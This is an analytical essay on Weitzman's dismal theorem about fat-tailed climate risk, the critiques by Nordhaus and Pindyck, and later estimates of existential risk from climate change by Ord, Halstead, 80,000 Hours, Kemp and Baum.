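Weitzman averaged the upper limits on S from 22 studies cited in AR4, weighting each study equally, and got a 5% chance that S exceeds 7°C. From a glance at the same distributions, he put the chance that S exceeds 10°C at 1%.

To include the carbon that warming itself releases, he raised the feedback factor, f, by 0.067. The increment came from a study by Torn and Harte (2006) of 420,000 years of Antarctic ice cores. The broader sensitivity is

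$$S_2 = \frac{1.2}{1 - f - 0.067}$$

An S of 7°C, which corresponds to an f of 0.83, becomes 11.5°C, and an S of 10°C becomes 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded these temperatures for his base case, in which a doubling of greenhouse gases has a 5% chance of causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of causing more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

These inputs have aged. As an illustration, the same formula applied to a 95th percentile of 5°C, the top of AR6's very likely range, gives about 6.9°C. The carbon correction adds 12.6°C to an S of 10°C but only 1.9°C to an S of 5°C, so better evidence against high values of S also removes most of the extra warming from released carbon. (The 0.067 is itself only a rough estimate.)

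William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built DICE, perhaps the best-known model of climate economics, objected to averaging the 22 studies. He thought they were more like repeated measurements of one quantity, in which case averaging their tails exaggerates the risk. Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that most climate scientists would see them as different models, and that even a 2% chance of S above 6.4°C would disturb him. Nordhaus's argument was stronger, because averaging keeps the tail of the least informative study, whereas the later assessments combined the evidence and put the upper limit much lower.

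In *Keys to Economics of Global Warming*, the economist Sungno Niggol Seo attacks the climate assumptions more broadly. Seo argues that Weitzman treats all scenarios as equally likely, assumes that governments will do nothing and looks too far ahead, and that studies of impacts do not support a catastrophe this century. The first two charges are overstated. Weitzman gives equal weight to studies rather than to emissions scenarios, and he assumes "gradually ramped-up remedies" in his headline odds. The third is a real disagreement about how far ahead to look, since Weitzman's catastrophes arrive after two centuries or more.

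### Is the value of survival unlimited?

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus concluded that the theorem makes an important point but holds only under limited conditions. He developed the objection in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). If $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might wipe out all consumption, then with no floor and η above 1, society should pay even if the chance of an impact is 1 in 10²⁰. Since nobody would accept that, Nordhaus prefers to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

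He also showed that the price is infinite only if the tail is fat relative to the growth in the value of consumption. Weitzman gets an infinite price from any power-law tail because his fat tail applies to the logarithm of consumption. If the fat tail applies to consumption itself, the price can be finite.

The MIT economist Robert Pindyck illustrates the disagreement with a calculation in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010). He supposes that warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, a far harsher assumption than DICE's. He compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution with a fat-tailed Pareto one, both with about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C is 0.7% with the thin tail and 4.1% with the fat one. If η is 2, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is 13 times normal with the thin tail and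 infinite with the fat one.

Pindyck then stops the value of consumption from rising beyond some temperature. The table applies his formulas with the cap at several different points.

| Value stops rising at | Consumption left at that point | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 11% | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10°C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
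| 50°C | 2% | 13.0 | 39.3 |

With a cap at 8°C, the thin tail is the more worrying of the two, because it has more probability at moderately high temperatures. Pindyck concludes that fat tails do not by themselves justify drastic action. (He also writes that *any* fat tail would make the uncapped value infinite, which is too strong. In his own set-up, a Pareto exponent of 3 instead of 4/3 gives a value of exactly 3.)

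Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, accepts that the infinity can be removed and calls it a "side show". He is concerned that the remaining finite number depends on where one puts the cap. The table supports this, since moving the cap from 10°C to 50°C triples the fat-tailed result and hardly changes the thin-tailed one. In his 2009 reply, Weitzman had also pointed out that Nordhaus's own model uses the kind of utility function that Nordhaus criticises.

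How much the cap matters in practice is partly an empirical question. In *Understanding the Improbable*, the economists Conte and Kelly (2021) survey attempts to answer it. Newbold and Daigneault (2009) found that people should pay 10% of consumption a year to eliminate all warming if consumption can't fall below 0.5% of today's level, and 99% if it can't fall below a ten-millionth. Costello and colleagues (2010) capped temperature instead, and found that moving the cap from 20°C to 50°C left the payment between 3% and 5%, but they assumed that 11°C of warming costs only a fifth of output. Millner (2013) replaced the utility function with one in which the value of consumption stays finite at zero. The price barely depends on the new function's added parameter once that parameter is above 1, but estimates of it range from negative to far above 1.

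These results undercut the idea that people should sacrifice nearly everything, since no society could exist at a floor of a ten-millionth, but they still leave room for a strong policy. Conte and Kelly point out that eliminating carbon emissions costs about 7.4% of world output in DICE, so anyone willing to pay that much should favour zero emissions, as the theorem would suggest. This comparison slightly favours Weitzman, because the payments in these studies are for removing all warming or all damage, and ending emissions would not undo the warming that has already happened.

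### Would a firm upper limit on S settle the matter?

Weitzman argues that even if S is bounded, the possible loss of welfare is unbounded for practical purposes, because damage at high temperatures is so uncertain. In the version of DICE he criticises, 10°C of warming reduces output by 19%. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, that leaves people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. He finds this loss implausibly small, and cites Sherwood and Huber (2010), who estimated that warming of 11°C to 12°C would expose more than half of today's population, where they now live, to heat that could kill within hours at least once a year.

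Weitzman's objection to DICE's damage formula is sound, but the replacement he prefers gives similar losses if warming stays below about 7°C. DICE leaves a fraction 1/(1 + aT²) of output, with a at about 0.0024, and Weitzman prefers e^(−aT²). With the same a, the loss at 7°C is 10.5% under the first formula and 11.0% under the second. At 20°C it is 49% and 62%. Below about 7°C, only a much steeper curve could bring consumption anywhere near the floor.

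A better argument for cutting emissions is that warming may mainly harm things that money can't easily replace, such as health and wild species. DICE in effect lets a richer world make up for warming with more goods, but growth is less of a remedy for losses like these. Weitzman reports that treating damage as hard to replace calls for much deeper emission cuts, even with no uncertainty about temperature. This argument doesn't depend on the dismal theorem, and it still holds if the cap on S is lower.

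### What could the money buy?

The theorem puts a price on a guaranteed unit of future consumption, which no one can buy. Nordhaus points out that the theorem includes no policy. The enormous harm from the very worst outcomes would be no reason to cut emissions if cutting them could not prevent those outcomes.

Karp (2009), whom Conte and Kelly discuss, showed that the conclusion weakens even if society can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. Suppose today's consumption is 1 and people set aside a share z of it. However bad things get, the future then has at least z, so with η at 2 an extra unit there is worth at most 1/z². An extra unit today is worth 1/(1 − z)². Ignoring discounting, once z passes one half, an extra unit is always worth more today, so society should never transfer more than half of its consumption, even though the first unit transferred is infinitely valuable.

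Cutting emissions, by contrast, guarantees nothing, but it prevents the most damage when S is high, which is when help is most valuable. In Millner's model, if cuts are effective enough at thinning the tail, the total payment becomes finite, and small cuts may suffice. Otherwise the payment stays infinite. Conte and Kelly say that economists do not yet know which case describes real technologies.

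Nordhaus's final argument is that people can change course if the climate turns out to be very sensitive, much as Allen and Frame argued about revisable targets. Weitzman calls this "an article of faith" because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long. By his rule of thumb, if the concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialization.

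But Weitzman also conceded that learning was an open question that could in principle decide the debate, and later models favour his critics. Kelly and Tan (2015) modelled a planner who starts with a fat-tailed belief about climate sensitivity and learns from each year's temperature. At first, this planner cuts emissions more than one who knows the true sensitivity. Within a few decades, the tail has thinned so much that the two follow nearly the same policy. Hwang and colleagues (2017) assumed that the uncertain feedbacks work more slowly. Learning then takes longer, but so does the warming, and the planner can still correct course. Both results assume that the planner acts on what the data show, which governments may not do.

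### Should vague risks count for less or for more?

Frame and Allen say in their chapter that we understand the chances of climate catastrophe too poorly to factor them reliably into decisions. Weitzman starts from the same ignorance but concludes that, other things being equal, a cautious decision maker should give extreme events more weight the more speculative their probabilities are.

Averaging shows why he has a point. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of a collapse is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The middle estimate is 1 in 10,000, but the average is about 1 in 300. With V at 1,000, removing a risk of 1 in 10,000 is worth 9% of consumption, and removing a risk of 1 in 300 is worth 77%. So being unsure by several orders of magnitude, as Frame and Allen are about hydrates and forests, is no reason to ignore a risk.

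The whole result depends on the 1 in 100, which may be no more than a guess. If research lowers the highest credible figure to 1 in 10,000, the average falls to about 1 in 15,000 and the share to 6%. Frame and Allen are right that such numbers are unreliable. Weitzman agrees, and doesn't claim to know how much to spend. He concludes that fat tails favour deeper emission cuts than the standard models imply, that economists should admit how fragile their estimates are, and that researchers should devote more of their effort to the extremes.

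## How has the tail been used to rank existential risks?

In his 2009 paper, Weitzman also compares climate change with other disasters whose worst cases might be as bad: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves), pandemics, "runaway computer systems" and nuclear proliferation. He judges climate change the most worrying, though he admits this may be "little more than raw intuition".

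He supports the judgement with two comparisons. Genetically modified crops could in theory spread their genes into wild plants and wreck ecosystems. But countless mutations have already arisen in nature, and very few outcompeted the wild types, so there is good reason to expect limited damage. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to say that the odds of a catastrophic asteroid impact are tiny. Nobody knows nearly as much about how the planet responds to such a fast injection of greenhouse gases.

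Weitzman gives a 1% chance of more than 20°C of warming within two centuries, and says this is roughly ten thousand times the chance of an asteroid impact of a size that occurs once in a hundred million years. The ratio should be 5,000, since the chance of such an impact in two centuries is 0.0002%. This error matters much less than the 1% figure itself, which came from estimates of climate sensitivity (S) that have since fallen.

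The dismal theorem can't produce this ranking by itself, because it applies to any danger with poorly known odds and no known limit on losses. If the price is infinite for both climate change and pandemics, comparing prices can't show which is worse. Capping the loss doesn't help either, because if every way of ending civilisation has the same catastrophe value (V), the ranking depends only on the probabilities.

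Weitzman accepts that other dangers may deserve the same analysis, but doesn't see that as a reason to exempt climate change. He argues that how much the theorem matters in each case depends on how much people know about the tail. This test is reasonable, but he applies it only to crops and asteroids, which are easy cases. Engineered pandemics and runaway computer systems have almost no track record, so by his own test they should worry us at least as much as the climate, which scientists have measured for over a century. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, makes a similar point in *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024). People could be wrong about AI and pandemics as well as about the climate, and researchers have put far more work into modelling the climate.

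### A chain of estimates

Later writers mostly dropped the theorem and tried to estimate the probability of disaster directly. They ask how much greenhouse gas people will emit, how much warming will follow, and how likely extinction or collapse is at that level of warming. If e is an emissions path, w a band of warming and X the catastrophe, then

$$P(X) = \sum_{e}\sum_{w} P(e)\,P(w \mid e)\,P(X \mid w)$$

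The tail of S affects only the middle term, P(w | e).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 90% chance of moderate emissions and a 10% chance of high emissions. If S has a fat tail, the chance of more than 6°C of warming is 5% on the moderate path and 35% on the high one, or 8% overall. If the tail is thin, the chance is zero on the moderate path and 6% on the high one, or 0.6% overall. The table combines these figures, and similar ones for less warming, with an assumed chance of catastrophe in each band of warming.

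| Warming | Chance, fat tail | Chance, thin tail | Chance of catastrophe at that warming | Risk per 100,000, fat tail | Risk per 100,000, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6°C | 8% | 0.6% | 1 in 100 | 80 | 6 |
| 4°C to 6°C | 22% | 9% | 1 in 1,000 | 22 | 9 |
| Below 4°C | 70% | 90.4% | 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 109 | 24 |

Warming above 6°C accounts for almost three quarters of the risk with the fat tail, but only a quarter with the thin tail. If the chance of catastrophe below 4°C is really 1 in 1,000, the thin-tailed total rises from 24 to 105, almost as high as the original fat-tailed total. With a thin tail, then, the total risk depends mostly on how well societies would cope with the warming they are likely to get.

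### Ord, Halstead and 80,000 Hours

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000. He considered warming as extreme as 20°C. Even then, some coasts and highlands would be cool enough for people. In a passage that Baum (2024) quotes in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Ord found it hard to see how heat stress could cause such a catastrophe.

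In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord says that a lot of the existential risk from climate change had come from the tail of S. When he wrote *The Precipice*, the IPCC's range left about a 1 in 6 chance that S was above 4.5°C. The IPCC has since lowered the top of its range, and the worst emissions scenario no longer looks plausible. Ord concludes that the risk has fallen, but gives no new figure for it. He notes that cutting emissions made the world safer, whereas the research on S showed that the risk had always been lower than it seemed.

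John Halstead estimates how much the world could warm in *Climate change and longtermism* (2022), a report written as part of the research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. (Longtermism is the view that influencing the very long-term future is a key moral priority.) On current policy, Halstead expects about 2.7°C of warming, with a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. If people burned all recoverable fossil fuels, the most likely warming would be 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C.

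Even then, he doesn't expect extinction. In the models he cites, a runaway greenhouse effect requires at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, more than the recoverable fuel could produce, and the Earth has been 17°C hotter several times without one. He finds it hard to put the risk of direct extinction above 1 in 100,000 over all time. For indirect risk, mainly through war between great powers, his best guess is also about 1 in 100,000, and he finds it hard to go above 1 in 1,000. Someone who gave the 1 in 1,000 figure a 5% chance of being right, and his best guess the other 95%, would get an average of about 6 in 100,000, six times his best guess.

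The fall in the chance of extreme warming is central to his case. In *Climate Shock* (2015), Weitzman and Gernot Wagner estimated an 11% chance of more than 6°C. In *Good news on climate change* (2021), Halstead and Johannes Ackva put it well below 1%, because clean energy had become much cheaper and the tail of climate sensitivity had thinned. But their figure assumes current policies continue and emissions stop in 2100. They present it as a change in the estimate and say they still disagree with each other about the absolute risk.

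80,000 Hours has moved in the same direction. Its *New report* (2016) treated climate change as a problem of "tail risks". Its profile *Climate change*, still online in July 2026, puts the risk of direct extinction below 1 in 1,000,000 and the contribution to other existential risks at about 1 in 10,000. An earlier version, which a reader quotes in a comment on *Climate change problem profile*, put that contribution at 1 in 1,000.

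Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the profile, checked the newer figure in an online comment. He assumed a 1% chance that climate change would cause a nuclear war and got an indirect existential risk of less than 1 in 100,000. He called this a bit small but consistent with his 1 in 10,000. If estimates that differ tenfold count as consistent, they are only good for rough comparisons.

In 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its top category and placed it alongside global health. It described the risk of direct extinction from climate change as comparable to Ord's estimate for an asteroid impact, whereas Weitzman had ranked asteroids thousands of times lower than climate change. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Weitzman was estimating the chance of 20°C of warming and 80,000 Hours was estimating the chance that everyone dies.

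Weitzman and 80,000 Hours were also answering different questions. Weitzman asked how much society should be willing to pay. 80,000 Hours asks where one more person can do the most good, so it ranks climate change lower because the world already spends about $1.3 trillion a year on it. Halstead would like governments to spend more on the climate, but he advises people to work on AI, engineered viruses or nuclear war because so few others do.

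### Food, war and institutions

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, thinks Ord and MacAskill answered the wrong questions. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023), he says Ord asked whether warming would make the entire Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill asked whether it would make large-scale farming impossible. But people could die out even if survival and farming were still possible.

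*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Kemp and colleagues, proposes a programme to fill research gaps on extreme climates in the distant future, mass death and illness, the fragility of societies, and the way climate change combines with other threats. The paper defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills a quarter of humanity and severely disrupts systems such as food supply, a much lower threshold than extinction.

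Beard, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe how such a catastrophe might unfold. Heat, extreme weather and pests reduce harvests. Hunger makes conflict and state failure more likely. Governments in turmoil stop protecting forests, fisheries and soils, and the damage to nature reduces harvests further. They call this loop a "global systems death spiral" but do not estimate its probability.

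The evidence that climate affects war is mixed. Kemp gives the example of the Maya city of Caracol, which came through one drought with few signs of breakdown but fell into a lasting crisis during a similar one, when it was already suffering from war and inequality. However, Beard and colleagues cite research suggesting that climate affects small-scale violence more than international war. This supports Halstead, who thinks that great-power war is by far the most dangerous kind and that its other causes matter much more than climate.

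Kemp also imagines how the last human might die. By 2075, the world has warmed by 4°C, and NATO is spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. International tensions rise, a nuclear war breaks out, and the spraying stops. Once the nuclear winter ends, temperatures soar, while a modified smallpox virus escapes from a laboratory. The survivors can't rebuild industry because humanity has already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels.

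Long stories like this can seem more likely than they are. If a story takes six steps, each with a one in five chance given the previous steps, the whole sequence has a probability of about 1 in 16,000. But many other sequences could end in extinction, so the probability of any one of them is a lower bound on the total.

Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, suggest asking how much climate change adds to the overall risk, instead of whether it "is" an existential risk. This is a better question, and it shows how much the indirect effects could matter. Suppose all other dangers together have a 10% chance of ending civilisation. If climate change made them 1% more likely, raising the total to 10.1%, it would add a risk of 1 in 1,000, as much as Ord's entire estimate for climate change. Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk, 1 in 100,000, would mean that climate change made them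 only 0.01% more likely.

That seems too small to assume with much confidence, since Halstead himself says that researchers have neglected the indirect risks. In his favour, a large part of the 10% might come from AI or engineered viruses, and it's less obvious how a warmer climate would make those more dangerous.

Halstead and 80,000 Hours also reply that someone worried about a nuclear war between great powers would probably do more to prevent it by working on that directly than by cutting emissions. Other dangers have indirect effects too, and a pandemic, for example, could also raise the risk of war. Kemp answers that many dangers have the same underlying causes, and that cutting emissions would be worthwhile anyway because of benefits such as cleaner air. Those benefits are a good reason to cut emissions, but they don't make climate change any more likely to end civilisation.

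Kemp is also less reassured by the progress on emissions and S. He cites a study that found a more than 35% chance that emissions exceed the IPCC's old worst case, because economic growth is uncertain. Halstead and Ackva put the chance of that scenario well below 5%, because it combines enormous wealth with huge coal use and little progress in clean energy. Their argument is convincing as long as clean energy keeps getting cheaper. Kemp also says that the IPCC's latest findings imply an 18% chance that S is at least 4.5°C. This looks too high, because the IPCC's ranges, on the usual reading, leave about a 17% chance that S is above 4°C and a 5% chance that it is above 5°C. The chance for 4.5°C should be between those two figures.

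His claim about what scientists study is better supported. Over 60% of the IPCC authors who answered a survey expected at least 3°C of warming this century, but fewer than 10% of the temperature mentions in existing IPCC reports refer to 3°C or more. 80,000 Hours finds it reassuring that nothing in the latest IPCC report suggests the destruction of civilisation, but that is weaker evidence if the reports contain little about the worst cases. Halstead replies that there is now a large literature on warming of up to 4.4°C. However, most of it concerns direct effects such as floods and crop losses, and he concedes that the economic models he trusts most leave out both tipping points and conflict.

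Kemp calls Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 largely baseless because even the best forecasters do badly beyond about a year. Halstead defends his rough numbers by arguing that people who refuse to quantify still have to make judgements, and that a model helps people see where they disagree. Halstead is right that some estimate is unavoidable, because anyone deciding what to work on is implicitly comparing the risks. But Kemp's objection is a good reason not to put much weight on small differences between the numbers.

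### Does uncertainty make the risk larger?

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues that uncertainty strengthens the case for concern. Suppose the severity of climate change follows a bell curve, and a global catastrophe begins three units above the average. If the standard deviation is one unit, the chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 740. If it's two units, the chance is about 1 in 15, although the expected severity is the same. Baum concludes that climate change should count as a global catastrophic risk until research rules it out.

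The argument works when the extra uncertainty includes worse outcomes, as Baum acknowledges. But it applies to every badly understood danger, so, like Weitzman's theorem, it can justify including a danger on a list of existential risks but can't determine where it ranks. Baum doesn't try to estimate how large the risk is.

He also criticises Ord for defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Baum argues that, by this definition, a disaster isn't an existential risk if humanity has even a tiny chance of recovering from it. This goes too far, because someone who is unsure whether people would recover from 20°C of warming can assign a probability to each outcome, and Ord did give climate change a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Baum is more convincing when he says that habitable land doesn't guarantee survival. The cooler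 areas might have poor soil or too little rain, and people might fail to organise themselves even if survival were possible.

Baum compares climate change with nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. In extreme versions of both, it's clear how huge numbers of people could die, although careful adaptation might save many of them. In moderate versions, a global catastrophe would depend on a complicated chain of famine, disease and conflict. He thinks it inconsistent to accept such a chain for nuclear winter and dismiss it for climate change. But nuclear winter could arrive within weeks, whereas warming takes decades, which gives people more time to adapt. Baum leaves open whether the slower pace helps, since people may also feel less urgency about a gradual problem.

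### How readers received the chapter

Baum has written about Frame and Allen's chapter at least twice. In the single sentence he gives it in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009), he reports that Frame and Allen think climate change is unlikely to be a global catastrophic risk any time soon, although they are too uncertain to rule it out, and that they consider climate alarmism unhelpful. This summary makes the chapter sound more reassuring than it is, because the book's definition of a global catastrophe includes "endurable" ones.

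In his 2024 paper, Baum illustrates scholars' disagreement about catastrophic climate change with the quotation "tough, but endurable" and Nordhaus's doubts about Weitzman's conclusions. He also groups the chapter with early studies that lack detail, especially about how climate change might affect the human population. 80,000 Hours lists the chapter as further reading in its climate profile, along with *The Precipice* and *Climate Shock*.
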